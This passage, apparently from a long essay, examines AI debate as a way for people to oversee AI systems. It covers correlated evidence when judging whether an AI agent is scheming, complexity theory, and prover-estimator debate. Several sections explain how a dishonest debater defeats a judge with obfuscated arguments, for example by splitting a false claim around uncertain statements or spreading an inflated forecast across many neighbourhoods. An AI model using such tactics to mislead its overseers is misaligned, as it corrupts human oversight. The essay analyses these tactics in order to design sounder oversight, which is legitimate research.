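Irving also co-wrote the most direct criticism of the oracle model, with Bowkis and two others. They object that existing protocols assume a single person can judge each sub-question clearly and correctly. Their example is a team that wants to know whether a new AI agent is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. One sub-question would be how relevant an experiment is, given that the researchers ran it on a different model they had built to study the problem. This is much narrower than the original question, but experts could still disagree about it, and a badly wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment.

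Asking more experts would measure this disagreement without settling it. Suppose half of them consider the experiment strong evidence and half consider it nearly worthless. The oracle model with varying answers represents this split as a "yes" with probability one half, so the program in effect tosses a coin. That may be reasonable if each expert could have gone either way. But if the experts belong to two schools of thought, the probability only reflects the size of each school, and the program is choosing between the schools at random.

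In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about part of the problem. Carlsmith thinks people have a pretty good record of evaluating normal science and should be able to evaluate alignment research that resembles it, but is less confident about conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that the two kinds of research are hard to separate. An AI agent that tests another system for bad behaviour seems to be doing a well-defined task, but it has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret what the system did and which results to present.

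They concede that splitting up a fuzzy task is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and they leave open how often this is true in alignment research. This is a little too generous, because the number of parts also matters. Suppose a judge would be right about a whole question 60 per cent of the time, and the question splits into ten parts that must all be true, each of which the judge gets right 90 per cent of the time. If the conclusion is false because of one part, Bob can point to that part, and the judge will catch the error 90 per cent of the time. But if the conclusion is true, Bob can look for any part that the judge would wrongly reject. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one such part exists, so the judge would accept a true conclusion only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent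 when judging the question whole. If the judge got each part right 99 per cent of the time, it would accept a true conclusion about 90 per cent of the time.

### Ten papers and one assumption

A judge can assess every part of an argument correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion by combining the parts badly. Debate usually splits a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every step is true. Whether the steps rely on the same evidence matters only when the judge is unsure of them. If ten steps are each 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 35 per cent if they are independent, and 90 per cent if they are all true or all false together.

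Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes ten research papers, each providing evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming. The papers might all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose a team initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the successor is scheming. If it isn't scheming, a paper always gives a reassuring result. If it is, a paper based on a correct assumption still gives a reassuring result half the time, and a paper based on a false assumption always does. Each assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false. The table gives the probability that the successor is scheming after different numbers of papers, all reassuring.

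| Reassuring papers | Each has its own assumption | All share one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

A single paper is equally informative in both columns, so a reviewer who checked the papers one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. But a team that treated ten papers as independent when they shared an assumption would estimate the risk at about 1 in 400 when it was really about 1 in 11. Another 90 such papers would hardly lower the true risk, because nearly all of what remains comes from the possibility that the assumption is false.

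If Bob knows about the shared assumption, he could point it out in a debate, and the judge could then consider how likely it is to be true. Some links between papers are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique, but Bowkis and colleagues expect others to remain unknown. Papers by copies of one AI agent reflect the same training data and biases, and the people who review them have biases in common too. The links can also change. If the successor learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

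Checking the papers in pairs might not reveal the problem either. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a third reports whether the coins match. Any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. Papers in a group can depend on each other in the same way.

Li and colleagues have since developed a protocol that doesn't require a deductive argument. In their example, everyone agrees in advance that a claim in social science is true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of the papers are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking one of her two-thirds at random. If she relies on 50 papers out of 99, Bob can object that a single error would reverse the result,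 and she loses.

This protects the judge against any pattern of false statements by Alice, including many that share a cause. But it relies on experts to judge correctly whether each paper is sound. If 60 of the 99 papers use a survey method with a flaw that no expert knows about, the experts will approve them all. Bob can't win by sampling papers, and the judge can't tell from the count that the 60 votes are closer to one independent vote. The agreed rule that the majority of papers decides was wrong for this case.

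Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the problem. Safety engineers already use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on each other, although these can include only the links somebody has thought of. A team could ask an AI agent to choose a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. They also propose having an agent write a small set of new papers summarising the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers, and the first would score higher the more accurate those predictions were. People would have much less to read, but if the original papers shared a false assumption, the best-scoring summary would probably repeat it.

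## Worst-case hardness and typical questions

Even if judges are reliable, the inference from the theorems to real questions needs its third premise, that worst-case results bear on the questions people actually ask. Worst-case guarantees cover typical inputs too, but a problem that is hard in the worst case may still be easy on typical inputs, since people may never meet the inputs on which fast algorithms fail.

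*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) describes the difference between worst-case and average-case hardness in terms of mistakes. If a problem is hard in the worst case, every fast algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes, since a programmer could fix finitely many with a table of corrections. If a problem is hard on average, every fast algorithm makes mistakes on a noticeable share of inputs. An algorithm that fails on one input of each length makes infinitely many mistakes, but on random 50-bit inputs it would fail only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

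The objection that the theorems are about the worst case is therefore a good reply to Leike's appeal to P ≠ NP, because P ≠ NP could be true even if a fast method answered every question a city council ever asks. But the objection does not weaken the debate theorem or the guarantee for doubly-efficient debate, so critics of those results need other grounds, such as the quality of the judge.

The same objection applies to some arguments against debate. The commenter who argued that nobody can build the optimal debaters in Hubinger's proposals, because they would have to solve problems outside P, also relied on worst-case hardness. If typical questions are easier, real AI systems may be able to debate them well. Anyone who discounts worst-case hardness as a reason to want debate should also discount it as a reason to think debate is infeasible.

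### Fast on average

Theorists make claims about typical inputs precise by assigning probabilities to the inputs. A distributional problem is a pair (L, D), where L is a decision problem and D gives a probability distribution over inputs for each size n. For example, Clique on networks where a coin toss decides each link and Clique on real friendship networks are different distributional problems. An algorithm could do well on one and badly on the other.

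The obvious definition of "fast on average", a low mean running time, fails because a slowdown that complexity theorists normally ignore can make a low mean impractically high. Suppose a method takes 2⁵⁰ steps on one 50-bit input and 2,500 steps on each of the others, and all 2⁵⁰ inputs are equally likely. The slow input adds only one step to the mean, which is about 2,501. On a slower machine that needs t² steps to do what the original did in t, a typical input takes 6.25 million steps, which is still quick for a computer, but the slow input takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps and raises the mean to about 10¹⁵.

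The median isn't a good measure either. An algorithm that takes polynomial time on 70 per cent of inputs and exponential time on the other 30 per cent has a good median running time, but Bogdanov and Trevisan think it would be absurd to call it efficient. Adi Shamir pointed out in 1979 that the mean is misleading in cryptography as well. An attack that quickly breaks two-thirds of the keys has broken the system, even if it is so slow on the remaining third that its mean running time is enormous.

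In 1986, Leonid Levin proposed a definition that allows an algorithm to be very slow on some inputs as long as they are rare enough. In an equivalent form, an algorithm runs in average polynomial time if there are a polynomial p and a constant ε above zero such that, for every n and T, the chance that it takes at least T steps on an input of size n is at most p(n)/T^ε. With p(n) = n² and ε = ½, the 50-bit example meets this definition on both machines. The algorithm with the good median fails to meet it for any choice of p and ε, because its chance of taking exponential time stays at 30 per cent however large n gets.

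Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, interprets this to mean that people can't find questions that are hard for the solver without doing a lot of work themselves. If inputs that take the solver T steps are as rare as Levin requires, the number of random draws needed to find one grows as a power of T.

Levin's definition is also equivalent to one about algorithms that may decline to answer. The user chooses a small fraction δ. The algorithm must run in time polynomial in n/δ, reply "I don't know" on at most a fraction δ of inputs, and be right on all the others. A weaker definition lets the algorithm give wrong answers on a fraction δ of inputs without warning. Impagliazzo did not know whether NP being easy on average under the weaker definition would make it easy under Levin's. The difference matters to a council, which can get a second opinion when an adviser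 admits to being unsure but has no reason to seek one when the adviser is confidently wrong.

### Professor Grouse and the five worlds

Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with what theorists could prove in 1995. To compare them, he retold the story of the schoolteacher who asked a class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, which the young Carl Friedrich Gauss did at once. In this version, the teacher, Professor Grouse, is an expert in complexity theory and wants to humiliate Gauss with a question he can't answer. Grouse has to be able to show the class the right answer afterwards, so it must be easy to check.

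| World | What is true there | Can Grouse stump Gauss? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something about as useful | No, because Gauss can turn any way of checking answers into a way of finding them |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average for any distribution that a fast program can sample from | Only with great effort: it might take Grouse a year to find a question that takes Gauss more than a month |
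| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse | Yes, but Grouse doesn't know the answer either |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but two strangers can't agree on a secret while others listen | Yes, and Grouse knows the answer |
| Cryptomania | Two strangers can agree on a secret while others listen, which makes public-key cryptography possible | Yes, and Grouse can agree on the question and its answer with a favourite pupil by talking in front of Gauss |

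P ≠ NP holds in every world except Algorithmica. In Heuristica, it is almost useless as evidence that checking an answer is easier than finding one, because a fast method finds the answer to nearly every question that comes up. To argue from complexity theory that typical questions are easier to check than to answer, one has to assume at least the hardness found in Pessiland.

Most theorists go further and believe we live in Cryptomania, according to *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*. If they are right, people can easily generate questions whose answers are hard to find and easy to check. For example, someone can use a computer to multiply two large random primes, then ask for the factors. But cryptographers design these questions to be hard, so the existence of such questions is no reason to think that forecasting how drivers will respond to a congestion charge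 is hard in the same way.

### From the worst case to the average case

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave open whether we live in Heuristica, a world where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Theorists would like to rule it out with a worst-case to average-case reduction, which uses any solver that works on most inputs to solve every input. If a problem that is hard in the worst case has such a reduction, it must also be hard on average.

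These reductions exist for some problems outside NP. A small example uses the formula x + y − xy, the arithmetic version of "x or y". Suppose a solver computes it modulo 101 and is right at 99 per cent of points, but fails at x = 1, y = 1. The missing value can be recovered by picking a random step, say 20 for x and 7 for y, and running the solver on the points one, two and three steps away, which are (21, 8), (41, 15) and (61, 22). It returns 63, 47 and 54. Along any straight line the formula is at most quadratic, so three values determine all the others. The value at the starting point is 3 × 63 − 3 × 47 + 54 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101, the correct value. Each of the three points is random on its own, so the solver gets all three right at least 97 per cent of the time. Repeating this with other random steps and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

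Bogdanov and Trevisan report that methods of this kind show worst-case and average-case hardness to be equivalent for classes such as EXP and PSPACE. The PSPACE result favours debate. If PSPACE contains problems that are hard in the worst case, it also contains problems that are hard on average, so the extra power that debate gives a judge isn't limited to rare inputs. But the method works on problems with a suitable algebraic structure. The council's question about whether to adopt a congestion charge lacks that structure, so the council can't work out the answer from the answers for a few random cities.

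In 1996, Miklós Ajtai showed that any method that solves random instances of one lattice problem in NP would also solve the worst instances of a related one. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, and these problems concern finding the shortest step from one grid point to another. Cryptographers have used Ajtai's result to design systems that are at least as hard to break, for a random key, as a lattice problem is to solve in its hardest cases. But nobody has shown that these lattice problems are NP-complete, and they have short proofs for "no" answers as well as "yes" answers, which theorists don't expect of NP-complete problems.

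An OpenAI model has since proved a worst-case result about the related problem of finding the grid point closest to a given target. Aaronson describes it in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* as showing that the problem is hard even to approximate within a polynomial factor. Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that an equivalence like Ajtai's for an NP-complete lattice problem would be enough to base average-case hardness on NP-completeness. The new result proves worst-case hardness but not such an equivalence, so it doesn't fill the gap left by Ajtai.

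Bogdanov and Trevisan also proved that the usual kind of reduction, called non-adaptive, almost certainly can't work for NP-complete problems. In a non-adaptive reduction, all the questions are fixed before any answers come back, as in the example with three points. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) formally states that if an NP-hard problem had such a reduction to an NP problem with random inputs, then coNP would be contained in NP/poly. For Sudoku, this would mean that every unsolvable grid has a short proof that it has no solution, which a fast checker could confirm with the help of some fixed advice for each grid size.

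That containment would also collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level. The hierarchy is a sequence of classes that correspond to debates with one turn, two turns, three turns and so on, so a polynomial-time judge could then settle in three turns anything it could settle in any fixed number of turns. Few theorists believe the hierarchy collapses. But the barrier doesn't show that NP-complete problems are easy on average. It doesn't rule out reductions that choose later questions based on earlier answers, or reductions that inspect the solver's code.

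Under one distribution of inputs, average-case performance is as bad as worst-case performance for every problem a computer can solve. This distribution favors inputs with short descriptions, and the probability halves with each extra bit in an input's shortest description. Suppose an algorithm makes a mistake on some input of length n. "The first input of length n on which this algorithm is wrong" is a short description of such an input, so that input has a fairly high probability. No program can calculate these probabilities exactly, and ordinary questions presumably don't follow them. But the example shows why it matters who chooses the questions, since debaters looking for a judge's mistakes will also make those mistakes more common.

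### SAT solvers

SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, show the gap between the worst case and practice especially clearly. The problem is NP-complete, but Fortnow reports that solvers and related tools can often handle practical problems with tens of thousands of variables and sometimes millions of constraints. With 10,000 variables, the number of possible assignments has more than 3,000 digits. Engineers use these programs to verify circuits and test software. The travelling salesman problem shows a similar gap. Bill Cook and colleagues found a tour of more than two million stars, about 28.9 million parsecs long, that is at most 683 parsecs (about 0.002 per cent) longer than the shortest one.

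Researchers don't fully understand why solvers do so well. One reader of Fortnow's post *Rethinking Heuristica* (Computational Complexity, 2024) listed half a dozen partial explanations from theory but concluded that nobody really knows. Even the simplest random formulas are poorly understood. Theorists believe that formulas made of randomly chosen clauses are hard when the number of clauses is in a certain range, but Bogdanov and Trevisan knew of no proof.

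Another reader pointed out that it is easy to write small formulas that defeat SAT solvers. A standard example encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes without sharing. A person sees at once that this is impossible, but the usual solving method takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. The reader thought such formulas remain hard partly because nobody needs to solve them. In this reader's view, typical formulas are easy because programmers tune their solvers for industrial formulas and users learn to avoid patterns that solvers can't handle. A third reader warned that solvers often fail in practice too, but people seldom publish the failures.

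In policy advice, too, councils and their consultants have probably learned to ask questions that existing methods can answer, such as how traffic will change over two years. A good record on those questions would be weak evidence of good performance on an unusual one, especially if an opponent chose it.

### The Unique Games theorem

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about worst-case hardness. A unique game has variables, each with a fixed set of possible values, and rules that each link two variables so that the value of one determines the other. If some assignment satisfies every rule, a program can easily find one by trying each value for one variable and following the rules to the others. Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard when the best assignment breaks even a small share of the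 rules.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) gives the exact theorem. For any ε and δ between 0 and ½, a polynomial-time program can turn every 3-SAT formula into a unique game. If the formula is satisfiable, some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the game's rules; otherwise, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ. With ε and δ both set to 0.01, a program could solve 3-SAT quickly if it could quickly distinguish games where at least 99 per cent of the rules can be satisfied together from games where at most 1 per cent can.

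Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the theorem implies that even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard for many optimisation problems. One example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Goemans and Williamson's method always achieves at least about 87.8 per cent of the maximum number of these links, and OpenAI's model also proved directly that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

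Unless P = NP, the theorem rules out only a fast method that comes within 1 per cent of the best division on every network. It does not make typical networks harder, so an engineer whose program has come that close on every network tried so far can keep using it. The hard games in the proof come from putting logical formulas through a very strange construction. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, described part of it as "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

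The theorem has a consequence for average-case hardness, but only for artificial distributions. If some NP problem is hard on average for a distribution that a fast program can sample from, then every NP-hard problem is also hard on average for a distribution that Bogdanov and Trevisan call "very unnatural". One could generate hard unique games by translating hard formulas, perhaps ones that represent breaking a cipher, as the proof describes, but few people would encounter such games by chance.

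Later that month, the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis showed that 3-SAT is easier in the worst case than most theorists had thought, but by Szeider's calculation this made no difference in practice either. The new algorithm also does not improve the worst-case bounds for every NP problem. Computational Complexity notes that translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the algorithm to help.

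### Optiland

Fortnow argued in 2022 that we are heading for a world he calls Optiland, where people get many of the benefits of P = NP without the main drawback, the loss of cryptography. Phones could recognise faces and translate speech, and AlphaFold could predict the shapes of proteins, but attacks on well-designed codes had made little progress beyond brute force on short keys. Fortnow's explanation was that cryptographers choose problems for their hardness and test them thoroughly, while most other NP problems come from applications or nature and tend not to be the hardest cases.

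Optiland seems to combine Heuristica with Cryptomania, but as Fortnow acknowledged in 2024, the two are incompatible under Impagliazzo's definitions. In Heuristica, NP problems are easy on average for every distribution that a fast program can sample from, while cryptography needs some NP problem to be hard on at least one such distribution. Fortnow concluded that theorists need a new world, perhaps called Practica, to describe problems that people can solve in practice. Experts on SAT solvers had told him that the hard problems are the ones people design to be hard. He wrote that he didn't know how to express this mathematically, or "even know the right questions".

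If Fortnow is right, AI systems may often find answers about as easily as they can check them, so P ≠ NP would be a poor reason for optimism about supervision. A sound check would be no weaker, though. For example, the proof that Cook's tour of British pubs is the shortest would be just as convincing if the tour had been easy to find.

Optiland also offers limited evidence about judgement tasks, because most of Fortnow's examples have a clear way to score answers, such as measuring the length of a tour. Success on such problems doesn't show whether AI systems will find good answers to questions where people disagree about what "good" means.

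### A claim that human-like AI is intractable

People have also used worst-case hardness to argue that AI systems can't learn certain things. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues said they had formally proved that creating AI with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about data.

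Van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer who can draw samples from a distribution of situations and human responses to them. The engineer must find a program, within a given length limit, that responds appropriately somewhat more often than chance. This is a very low standard for human-like behaviour, so proving even this task intractable would be impressive.

Their proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which earlier work had shown to be intractable. The input is a source of examples, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to say which. If the engineer had a learning method that worked, someone could solve this problem by giving it the examples and testing the program it produced on new ones. The program would beat chance only in the first case. Since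 Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues concluded that no practical learning method of this kind exists.

Guerzhoy objects that the distribution changes halfway through this argument. It starts as human responses to situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, including one whose labels come from a cryptographic function. Nobody expects a learning method to succeed on every such distribution, and one that fails on some could still learn human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. For instance, a record of people's chess moves will mostly follow the rules of chess.

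Guerzhoy argues that nothing in the proof is specific to human behaviour, so if it worked, it would also show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images, or even to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard because SAT is NP-complete. If every clause in the formula has at most two parts, a fast algorithm can solve it.

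Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. If they use pen and paper and the data includes their working, the task may become much easier to learn. If the data omits the working, the task can become impossible for reasons that have little bearing on whether AI can learn to behave like people. For example, no method could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key.

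I think Guerzhoy is right about the proof.

The theorem averages over situations, because the program only has to beat chance on random samples. But it takes the worst case over distributions, so it doesn't show that a typical distribution is hard to learn. Guerzhoy claims only that this proof leaves open whether human-like behaviour is learnable. The same reasoning applies to supervision, where the existence of some hard inputs doesn't show that typical policy questions are hard to answer and easy to check.

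### A distribution of policy questions

Nobody has a mathematical definition of the distribution of policy questions, so nobody can prove that they are easy or hard on average. Guerzhoy raises the same problem for human behaviour, and suggests that researchers could perhaps test some claims about behaviour empirically instead. Impagliazzo points out that even for ordinary computing problems, the distributions that arise in practice are often difficult to characterise, so an analysis based on a convenient distribution may not capture how hard real instances are.

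Theorists can sometimes avoid naming a distribution by proving a result for a whole family. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention an argument that a fast program should be able to sample from any distribution that occurs in nature. Impagliazzo and Levin showed that if a certain artificial NP problem is easy on uniformly random inputs, then every NP problem is easy on average for every distribution that a fast program can sample from. But if cryptography is possible, this family includes hard distributions, so NP problems can't all be easy on average across it. Theorists would have to separate the distribution of policy questions from the cryptographic ones, which requires knowing a mathematical property of policy questions.

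Research questions add a further complication because each tends to grow out of the answer to another. Impagliazzo used this to show how Heuristica could differ from Algorithmica. In Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem can depend on how long it took to think up. Suppose solving always takes twice as long as thinking up, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes one day to think up and two to solve, it takes three days to reach the second. It takes nine days to reach the third and 59,049 days, or more than 160 years, to reach the eleventh. The chain soon becomes impractical even though every problem in it is "easy on average".

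People also often want the best option, which may be far from typical. Impagliazzo's example is a chip designer who wants the smallest circuit for a certain job. In Heuristica, a program could check most circuits correctly and still fail on the smallest ones, which are the only ones the designer cares about. A council could face the same problem if an AI system searched thousands of possible charging schemes and proposed the one with the highest predicted benefits. That scheme might be unlike any that people had tested their judgement on.

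Even without a formal distribution, the council can test an AI adviser on past questions whose outcomes are known. Suppose 90 per cent of these questions are routine and 10 per cent are new in kind, and the adviser gets 99 per cent of the routine ones and 59 per cent of the new ones right. Its overall score is 95 per cent. If half the questions over the next ten years are new in kind, the same adviser will be right only 79 per cent of the time. The council could report the two scores separately, but to do so it would have to know in advance which differences between questions matter.

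A worst-case guarantee avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how often each question comes up. That is a strong reason to want one, even for people who never expect to meet a worst-case input, and it is stronger still when debaters can steer the judge towards hard cases. Some debate protocols offer only average-case guarantees, and anyone who relies on them has to specify the distribution of questions they are averaging over. For the council, a worst-case guarantee could cover whether the revenue forecast for any city follows from its stated assumptions. Whether people are usually right about the assumptions themselves depends on which assumptions they have to judge.

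## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

The fourth premise of the inference is that trained systems play well enough for results about optimal play to apply. Irving and colleagues assumed their debaters had unlimited computing power, so when Alice divides a false claim into parts, Bob always knows which part is false. Real systems have limits, which might not matter if those limits hurt liars as much as honest debaters, but some false arguments are easy to construct and very hard to refute.

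*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose two debaters are given a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without finding them, so both debaters know it isn't prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but to find out which, he would have to learn roughly where the factors are, and RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. If he challenges a range at random, Alice splits it again. After about a thousand rounds they reach a single number, which is almost certainly not a factor. The judge does the division, finds a remainder and declares Alice the winner.

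Bob won the debate about counting primes because he could count the primes in each half of the range himself, but he can't do the equivalent here. Researchers call Alice's case an obfuscated argument, a false argument with many steps in which neither debater can find the error.

### Debates about icebergs

Irving and others noticed early on that optimal play in a debate could require impossible amounts of computation. Experiments with people then showed that a dishonest debater could exploit this in ordinary language.

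*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the experiments, which a team at OpenAI ran from 2019 with people as the judge and both debaters. The debaters understood a physics problem and argued about it in front of a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

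The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Puzzles like this have one clear answer and need little mathematics, but their concepts confuse most people.

Free-text debates didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater would ignore questions, pretend not to understand them or change the subject. The team kept adding rules to stop the tricks it found, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) lists them.

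| What went wrong | New rule |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater dodged questions about weak points | Each side lists its claims, and the debate continues on one disputed claim |
| Claims were true one by one but misleading together | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support overall |
| Words changed their meaning during the debate | A debater can question a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point |
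| A debater asked the same question again and again | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a small part of one's score |
| Overstating a probability (99.99 per cent instead of 98) usually paid off | Debaters score by how accurate their probabilities are |
| Two claims were each plausible but couldn't both be true | Debaters give each probability on the assumption that the earlier answers are right |

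The third rule, cross-examination, dealt with a trick about a floating iceberg that contains air. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The ice alone displaces more, but the ice and air together displace the same amount. Under cross-examination, the debater has to say whether "the iceberg" includes the air before knowing which half of the argument the opponent will attack. Human debaters can't be copied, so a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can answer for them.

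None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. In one debate, Beth Barnes played both sides. She believed that water would squirt equally far from two pipes if there were no friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said the liar usually replies that if there were a flaw, the opponent should be able to point to it.

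A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. One honest argument already had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single claim to favour the honest side. Physicists take shortcuts they trust from experience, but in a debate they have to replace each one with steps a layperson can follow. The honest debater also can't easily convince a judge that the opponent's whole approach looks suspicious, because that suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems.

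Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA. This is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast checker, using some random choices, can confirm with high probability. Most theorists expect MA to equal NP. If it does, limiting the debaters removes nearly all of the extra power that debate has in the 2018 theorem, because a judge can already verify "yes" answers to NP problems when a single system supplies the proofs.

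The experiments are better evidence that obfuscated arguments exist than that they are common. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying, but they published no success rates. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the answer was that the team hadn't tested this systematically.

### How Alice makes an easy question hard

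Barnes and Christiano also describe a way to construct such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice defends each claim by bringing in another uncertain statement, worded so that it adds no new falsehoods. She has 1,024 claims after ten rounds and about a million after twenty, and only one of them is false.

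The same thing can happen with a forecast. Suppose Alice says a congestion charge would remove 15,000 car trips a day, and Bob knows from similar cities that the figure should be about 12,000. Alice divides her total among 500 neighbourhoods. Her local forecasts are on average six trips too high, which nobody could detect, so Bob has good reason to reject the total but can't show that the forecast for any particular neighbourhood is wrong. Barnes and colleagues describe a similar trick in which a debater inflates a count and spreads the excess over many small ranges.

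Typical questions may well be easier than worst-case ones, but this is less reassuring when an opponent chooses the argument. The council's question may be typical, and an AI system may be able to answer it correctly from experience. But in the debate, Bob has to answer the sub-questions Alice selects, and she can look for ones that are hard for him. For example, testing whether a number is prime is easy, but she turned it into a search for factors. Professor Grouse, who wanted to stump Gauss, had to be able to show the class the right answer afterwards, but Alice doesn't need to know which of her claims is false. Testing Bob on ordinary questions would therefore give little information about how he will handle hers.

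Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out every step in advance, so it only works for arguments short enough to write out. For the 617-digit number, she would have to list about 10³⁰⁸ possible factors.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, lets Alice keep splitting claims but gives Bob an easier job. He no longer has to find the false step. He only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. In the revised version of July 2026, the protocol works like this:

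1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice earns a small reward if a random draw using Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims and says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other.
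4. The protocol works out what these imply for the claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier probability. Alice gains points in proportion to any difference if she predicted its direction, and loses points if she predicted the opposite.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that sub-claim in place of the claim.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining sub-claim, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the person's answer.

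Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes grow at each level, so if Alice exposes a lie late, Bob loses more than he gained from it earlier.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 steps, all of which must be true for the claim to be true. One step is false, and nobody knows which. Bob says that the claim is false and that exactly one step is false, so he gives each step a 99 per cent probability of being true. His probabilities are consistent, because one false step is enough to make the claim false. Alice has to choose a step to pursue, and she will almost certainly choose a true one. Bob's probability for that step is wrong by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing.

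Now suppose that all 100 steps and the claim are true. Bob can lie by giving the same numbers. He is again wrong by only one point on each step, and an honest Alice also gains almost nothing. The protocol can't distinguish these two cases, so it guarantees a reward for honesty only when Alice has a less delicate argument.

The formal condition is called stability. A split is ρ-stable if, when each sub-claim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors coincide. For 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100. If a claim holds when most papers support it, and two-thirds do, ρ is 4. To deny that claim consistently, Bob would have to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on at least one paper, and Alice could pick that paper.

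The words "however the errors coincide" reflect a correction. The original definition limited the error in each sub-claim given the answers to the earlier ones, which made the main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake and are now co-authors.

With the corrected definition, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average if she has a stable argument with d levels and knows the answer to every sub-claim. If she lies, Bob can hold her reward close to zero without using much more computing power than she does, even if her argument is unstable. So an unstable argument can keep people from getting a true answer, but it doesn't help a false one win.

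This guarantee is average-case. If the debaters reach equilibrium in training, Alice will be right on nearly all questions drawn from the training distribution, but any particular question could be one of the exceptions.

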